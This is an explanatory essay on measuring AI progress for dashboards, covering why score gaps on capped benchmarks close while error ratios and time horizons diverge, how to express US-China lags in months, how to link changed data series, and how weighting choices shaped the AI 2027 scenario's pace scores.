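Log log growth is the dividing line between gaps that keep widening and gaps that close. If performance equals log *C*, the leader gains log *b* each year and the follower log *a*, so the gap widens by the same amount every year. If performance equals log log *C*, the gap settles at log(log *b*/log *a*), which is about 0.6 for the growth rates above. If performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, the gap closes.

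The same two developers can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly 90 times as much training compute to halve its error rate. At the growth rates above, that takes the leader a little under two years and the fixed-budget developer about three and a half. In round numbers, suppose it takes two years and four, and both start with a score of 84%:

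| Year | Fixed budget | Leader | Gap in scores | Follower's errors for each of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 0 points | 1 |
| 4 | 92% | 96% | 4 points | 2 |
| 8 | 96% | 99% | 3 points | 4 |
| 12 | 98% | 99.75% | 1.75 points | 8 |
| 16 | 99% | 99.94% | 0.94 points | 16 |

Someone who watches the scores from year 4 onwards sees the follower catching up. Someone who watches the errors sees the leader pulling away.

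The paper illustrates the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals, say after every few hours' worth of human work, and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. The first engineer cares about success rate, which can't exceed 100%, and the second cares about task length, which has no upper limit.

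The two engineers can see the same pair of models very differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. Model A makes an error on 1% of steps and model B on 0.1%. The engineer who checks every 10 steps finds the code correct 90% of the time with A and 99% with B. The engineer who wants to hand over the longest task with a 50% chance of success can give A 69 steps and B 693. Later the error rates fall to 0.1% for A and 0.001% for B. The engineer who checks often now finds the code correct 99% of the time with A and 99.99% with B, and could reasonably buy the cheaper model, while the other engineer can now give A 693 steps and B about 69,000.

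Fogelson and colleagues do a similar calculation with METR's time horizons, starting with a leader and a follower level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success on 1-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by early 2033. Over the same period, the gap between the two time horizons grows from about 6 hours to about 14,000 hours. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. They also assume that horizons double every 7 months, which is much slower than METR's recent estimates.

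Chess has already shown both patterns. Stronger engines keep gaining rating points over weaker ones, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the phone has caught up with the supercomputer in wins against people. In the paper's terms, win rates against a fixed opponent are meek, but the strength behind a rating is not, because it can grow without limit in a game without draws.

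### What the theorem leaves open

The result concerns the very long run, but a dashboard covers months. In the table above, the gap in scores grew for four years before it began to shrink. Fogelson and colleagues accept that convergence may take a long time, and that a measure can behave like a mighty one until then.

They also assume that followers benefit from every improvement in chips and methods. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, followers will catch up more slowly, but the result still holds as long as some progress is shared. The assumption about spending could also fail. If revenue stops justifying ever larger training runs, the gap in computing power may shrink, and a lead on measures without a ceiling could shrink with it.

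A measure without a ceiling can still level off in practice. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the paper notes that giving a model more computing power per task has so far brought sharply diminishing returns. The theory also does not cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a lead of 0.01 points can be enough to win it.

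Two rivals' scores on a test with a ceiling will tend to draw together whether or not the less capable one is catching up in any other sense, so a narrowing gap on such a test is weak evidence of convergence. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about the United States and China, whose gap could grow on one measure and shrink on a similar one. Their paper does not settle whether China or any other follower is catching up. Policy can depend on which measure is used. Limits on a country's access to chips may only delay it in building a model that can do one dangerous thing reliably, but the same limits could preserve a lasting gap between its models and the leader's.

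### How far behind in months

A lag in time, meaning how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, avoids some of these problems. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, a rough lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's pace in points per year. Both are based on differences in score, so the scale's arbitrary zero and unit cancel out, and the result is a length of time.

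How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the index is rising. If the index for leading models rises by 15 points a year, about its rate in mid-2026, a gap of 5 points equals four months of progress. At 30 points a year, it equals two months. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows from 5 points to 10. A dashboard that reported only points would then seem to show the follower losing ground, while one that reported only months would show no change.

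Uncertainty about the gap makes the lag uncertain too. At a rate of 15 points a year, each point equals 0.8 months of lag, so a 5-point gap that could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points gives a lag of 2.4 to 5.6 months.

A lag also doesn't predict when the follower will reach the leader's present score. If the follower is 5 points behind and gains only 10 points a year, it will need six months to reach that score, even though the leader had the follower's score only four months ago. Between the follower's releases, the lag grows by one month every month, then drops when the follower publishes a new model. An arrow based on two readings three months apart may therefore reflect only when models were released.

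In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on the ECI. This figure is not comparable with estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fogelson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups are not the same, and the three-month figure is an average over a long period rather than the gap at one date. The two figures therefore do not show that the gap grew from three months to four.

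Some forecasters think the index understates China's lag. A lag of four months in the summer of 2026 would imply that a Chinese company already had a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. No such model seemed to exist. Companies with weaker models may train them harder for well-known tests. The tests in the index may also leave out abilities in which the American lead is larger.

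Results on single tests give this objection some support. In ARC Prize's results from June to November 2026, the highest score by a Chinese model on ARC-AGI-2 was 78.1%, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached in October. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% in February, so the lag on that test was at least eight months. On ARC-AGI-3, the same DeepSeek model scored 5.8%. American models had passed that level between March, when the best score was 0.5%, and early July, when GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%. If both scores come from the standard set-up, the lag was between three and seven months.

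ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a gap in scores can be a poor measure of how long one developer will take to catch up with another. DeepSeek's 5.8% was 57 points below GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7%, but the American companies had covered almost all of that distance in the two months before September. DeepSeek might do the same or take much longer, and the scores can't show which. Companies usually give the name "Flash" to smaller and cheaper models, so China's best may be closer than these results suggest.

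A fair entry gives the lag with a range and mentions the objection:

On the ECI, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. In October, the lag was three to seven months on one separate test and at least eight months on another. The index may understate the lag.

### Repairing a comparison

The best fix is to run both systems on the same set-up, with the same settings, in the same week, but this can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, so testing four such models might cost around $100,000. Most dashboard teams will have to wait until the test's owner publishes matching results, as ARC Prize has now promised to do for both set-ups.

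If nobody can repeat the measurements, an overlap between the two series may be enough to link them. Suppose a company reported capital spending of $40 billion for 2024 and $50 billion for 2025. It then began to include leased equipment, and reported $60 billion for 2025 and $90 billion for 2026 on the new basis. Both series include 2025, and the new figure for that year is 1.2 times the old one. Multiplying the 2024 figure by 1.2 gives $48 billion, so spending rose by about 88% from 2024 to 2026. Comparing $40 billion with $90 billion would have given 125%.

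This assumes that leases made up the same share of spending in 2024 and 2025. The team could check this with a second year of overlap. METR's time horizons show why the check is necessary. When METR changed its tasks, the measured gap between GPT-5 and an older GPT-4 model widened from 16 times to 59. A linking factor calculated from GPT-5 would therefore be almost four times as large as one calculated from GPT-4, so no single factor can join the two versions.

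How to link two series also depends on their scale. Multiplying by a constant works for dollars, watts and other ratio scales. For an interval scale, the team needs at least two points of overlap, because both the zero and the size of the unit may have changed. Scores with a ceiling are the hardest to link. The share of firms that said yes rose by a factor of about 1.7 when the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI, and the same factor would turn an old result of 60% into 102%. Adding a constant doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3 either, because the adapted set-up raised the four models' scores by different amounts, from 16.5 to 47.7 points.

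Ranks are a weaker substitute, and a team can use them only when every reasonable method gives the same order. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, so that order is fairly safe, although their adapted scores are almost equal. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of both Astra models on the standard set-up and behind them on the adapted one, so the dashboard shouldn't rank it against them without naming the set-up.

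When none of these repairs is possible, the dashboard can still print both values and leave out the gap:

On ARC-AGI-3, the order of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra depends on the set-up. In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, although the source does not label the set-up for the Claude Fable 5.2 score.

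## Combining many indicators into one score

A dashboard that reports both set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, along with many other rows, leaves readers to combine the results themselves, and many would prefer a single number. Benchmark saturation is another reason to want one. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* explains that saturation had made it harder to compare leading models on any single benchmark, and that Epoch AI introduced the ECI to address this.

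To combine measures into one score, a team puts them on a common scale, gives each a weight, and averages them. Each step involves a choice that can change the score even if the data stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a company's revenue will grow from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year, and it reaches $3 billion. On a linear scale, the company made 0.25 of the predicted progress, because it gained $2 billion of the predicted $8 billion. A logarithmic scale is also reasonable and gives 0.5, because revenue tripled once instead of the predicted twice.

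A team that combines indicators without setting weights is choosing to weight them equally. If three indicators are about chips and one is about test scores, chips count three times as much as test scores.

The choice of average also affects the score. If one measure moves half as fast as predicted and another twice as fast, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like progress ahead of the forecast. The geometric mean, here the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1, which matches the forecast. With either average, a fast measure offsets a slow one, so rapid revenue growth could hide a stall in capability.

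The ECI is easier to defend than most combined scores because it includes only tests, and models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Revenue, chips and research uplift do not reflect a common quantity in the way that test scores do.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming by about the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, and the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) checked the first of them.

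The grading gives each prediction a pace score, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A score of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so the share of the predicted gain was:

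(74.5 − 72)/(85 − 72) = 2.5/13 ≈ 0.19

A score like this is fragile because the predicted gain was only 13 points. If the starting value had been 70% instead of 72%, the result would have been 4.5/15, or 0.30. The score also depends on the date used. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, which is 0.68 of the predicted gain, but that was about six months after the predicted date.

Other rows gave very different results:

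| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome | Pace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two published trajectories | One set of measurements | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Research uplift | A rise from the authors' early-2025 estimate | Little above that estimate | 0.17 |

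Revenue and valuation averaged 0.80, which does not describe either one. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors were very unsure about the largest training run.

The AI Futures Project put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. To get this figure, it averaged within categories and then across them. Different versions of that calculation gave 58% to 66%. Without grouping by category, the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

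The results differ largely because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which gives it 47% of the weight in an average of individual predictions. With five equally weighted categories, for instance, it would have 20%. The authors preferred categories because they are mainly unsure what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason if the question is how soon AI will automate research, but someone planning power stations could just as reasonably prefer the 75%.

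The 65% also leaves out the scenario's qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of these to be on pace, but they had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and estimated the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

### When the baseline moves the score

METR's measurements of time horizons produced two pace scores because the authors had published two predicted trajectories. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. If time horizons were one of five equally weighted categories, switching trajectories would move the combined score by almost 8 points, about the width of the whole range from 58% to 66%.

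The uplift row has a different problem. The scenario predates METR's first coding trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. Its authors later lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, and their revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

Suppose, for example, that a scenario predicts uplift will rise from 1.10x to 1.30x in a year, but later evidence suggests that it started at 1.00x and reached 1.14x. Measured from the old starting value, uplift gained 0.04 of the predicted 0.20, a pace score of 0.2. From the corrected value, it gained 0.14, a pace score of 0.7. Uplift is therefore well below the level in the scenario, though it is growing at a rate not far behind the predicted one.

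The AI Futures Project said that using the old starting value arguably grades the forecast too harshly. That is fair if the score is meant to measure speed. But a forecaster who set the starting value too high made an error, and correcting the value would hide it. A dashboard could show the level and the rate of change in separate rows.

### Why 65% and 75% are not a trend

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They used 75% as their main figure. The rise from 65% in February to 75% in August does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

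Some of the rise was probably real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up with it. But the authors had also changed what they counted. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They split uplift into separate estimates for public models and for models inside companies. They also left out a prediction about the computing power of China's leading company because they had too little data.

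Dropping one low score can raise an average considerably. If five rows in a basket score 0.19, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.64. Without the first row it is 0.75, although nothing in the world has changed. It was sensible to drop predictions whose dates had passed, but the two results still don't form a series.

The largest miss in August was public interest in AI, which the authors had measured with a survey question. They later suggested that they should perhaps have excluded this row, since public interest doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The argument is sound, but it would be more convincing if they had made it before they knew the result, because it is easy to find a good reason to remove an inconvenient row afterwards.

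### The November update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) leads with an estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of AI 2027. The estimate follows from METR's assessment of the company. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it added 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, to the original speed of 1, which gives about 1.7x.

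A measure that is "five months ahead" of the scenario can also be expressed as a pace. November 2026 was 19 months after the scenario's publication, so the measure had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, which is 126% of the scenario's pace. A chart with points at 65%, 75% and 126% would appear to show a sharp acceleration, but the last point would come from a single measure at one company and the other two from averages of many measures.

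That measure is also uncertain. AI's contribution would be only 1.24x if the share stayed at 80% but the speed-up were 1.3x, the low end of METR's range.

Still, the update exposes a weakness of the August average. A dashboard that showed only "75% of the predicted pace" would not have shown readers that uplift, its most important component, was also its most uncertain. Uplift had one of the lowest pace scores in the August grading, but three months later a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues write that even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November had been less than 4%.

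### What a rough pace is good for

The authors use the score as a check on their other forecasts. They write a detailed scenario, wait, see whether events are roughly on track, and then adjust the forecast to be faster or slower. In the scenario, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence takes about a year, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending after about 32. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

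The score does not need to be very precise. By the same arithmetic, the transition would begin 30 months after publication at 70% of the pace and about 23 months after at 90%. That seven-month difference is small compared with the gap between the authors' own forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

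Kokotajlo was encouraged that a pace of 75% implied about the same date as three other methods, and he moved his forecast one month earlier as a result, a modest and reasonable use of a rough number. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for the other methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

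Critics dispute what the rows measure. According to Naam, the tasks in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as those that models complete with 80% success at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those at Google. A grading based on these internal records would put the time-horizon row far behind schedule, even though it scores 0.66 or 1.04 on METR's tasks. Averaging the rows would not resolve which kind of task is the right one to use.

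In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the forecasters were right to expect faster progress in November but should have done so months earlier. He asks whether they are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on a graph of Anthropic's combined index. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the forecasters all consider it likely.

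The main limitation of a pace score on a dashboard is that it depends on the forecast as much as on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the results of the AI Digest survey one measure at a time. Turning its seven median forecasts into pace scores gives a mean of about 1.2. Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than the survey forecasts but about a third slower than AI 2027 predicted. The two gradings differ mostly because AI 2027 had predicted more progress. Averaging the survey scores would also hide some large errors, since they range from 0.14 for public concern about technology to 2.3 for revenue.

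Averaging can make a forecaster look accurate when their errors are in opposite directions. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes one participant's predictions in the same survey as somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, and these errors would partly cancel in an average.

### Progress bars and verdicts

AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) gives a single percentage for how far the world has moved towards the future that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in a 2024 essay. On November 30, 2026, it was 18%. This is the average of 18 scores, each from 0 to 100, for predictions such as preventing nearly all infectious disease (31), doubling the human lifespan (10) and 20% annual economic growth in developing countries (5).

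Weighting makes little difference here. The averages for the tracker's four groups are 22% for biology and health, 19% for the mind, 13% for the economy and 17% for governance, and averaging the groups gives 17%. The scores have no unit, so a score of 10% for doubling lifespan from 75 years to 150 does not mean that people live 7.5 years longer. According to the site, each score is a judgement and "not a measurement". But "18% of the way" looks like a measurement, and someone could easily conclude that 18% in two years leaves about nine years to go.

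The tracker's rules make the total even harder to interpret. An AI model reviews the week's news, and a score can rise only if AI played a direct part in an improvement, but it can fall whether or not AI was involved. In late November the score for infectious disease fell by 2 points because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. The total therefore measures neither the state of the world nor AI's contribution to it. Scores also cannot change by more than 3 points a week, so even after a complete cure for cancer, the cancer score would take 27 weeks to rise from 20 to 100.

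The site publishes every component, its rules and a log of changes, so readers can ignore the combined score of 18% and look at the components instead. Many organisations that publish combined scores make this much harder.

A scorecard that gives each prediction its own verdict avoids averaging. A mid-2026 scorecard covered *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It listed three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also included the reasons for each verdict and what would change it. The prediction that freely available models would fade was marked wrong, but the question would be reopened if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

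Verdicts have weaknesses too. Investment in AI exceeded the essay's projections but received the same "on track" as predictions that were only holding up. One reader thought "wrong" was too strong a verdict on the prediction about freely available models, because those models were still well behind the best ones. The scorecard also favours predictions that are concrete enough to grade, and those may not be the most important. But readers can see exactly which verdicts they disagree with. A single percentage would hide the verdicts, and it could be either 38% (three on track out of all eight predictions) or 75% (three out of the four judged on track or wrong).

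### Rules for publishing a combined score

A dashboard should show the components next to the total, in the same type size and with their starting values. A reader who sees 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.16 for revenue will understand that 65% describes neither.

The team should also publish the result under other reasonable weights and methods. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR did something similar for its estimate of Anthropic's progress by varying its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. For AI 2027, an accurate entry for February would have been "about 65% of the predicted pace (58% to 84%, depending on how the predictions are averaged)".

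The set of measures should stay fixed. If the team has to drop a row, it should recalculate the earlier scores without that row. In the five-row example, this would change the old score from 0.64 to 0.75, and the apparent rise would disappear. If the team adds a row, it needs earlier values for that row, or the chart needs to show a series break.

When indicators have different units, counting how many fall into each category is usually better than averaging them. The team should set the category boundaries beforehand, for instance by calling a pace score from 0.8 to 1.2 "on pace". It should also group near-duplicates first, because seven rows about computing power would dominate a count just as they dominate an average. The verdict on an indicator can include a delay. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that a score on a test of computer use did not pass the scenario's August 2025 value until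 October 3. "Reached about two months late" is easier to understand than a fraction of a predicted gain.

For the AI 2027 predictions, the dashboard could print:

As of February 2026, revenue was ahead of the scenario, and computing power was mostly on pace. Software repairs, company valuation and research uplift were behind. Time horizons were on pace or behind, depending on which of the two trajectories they are compared with.
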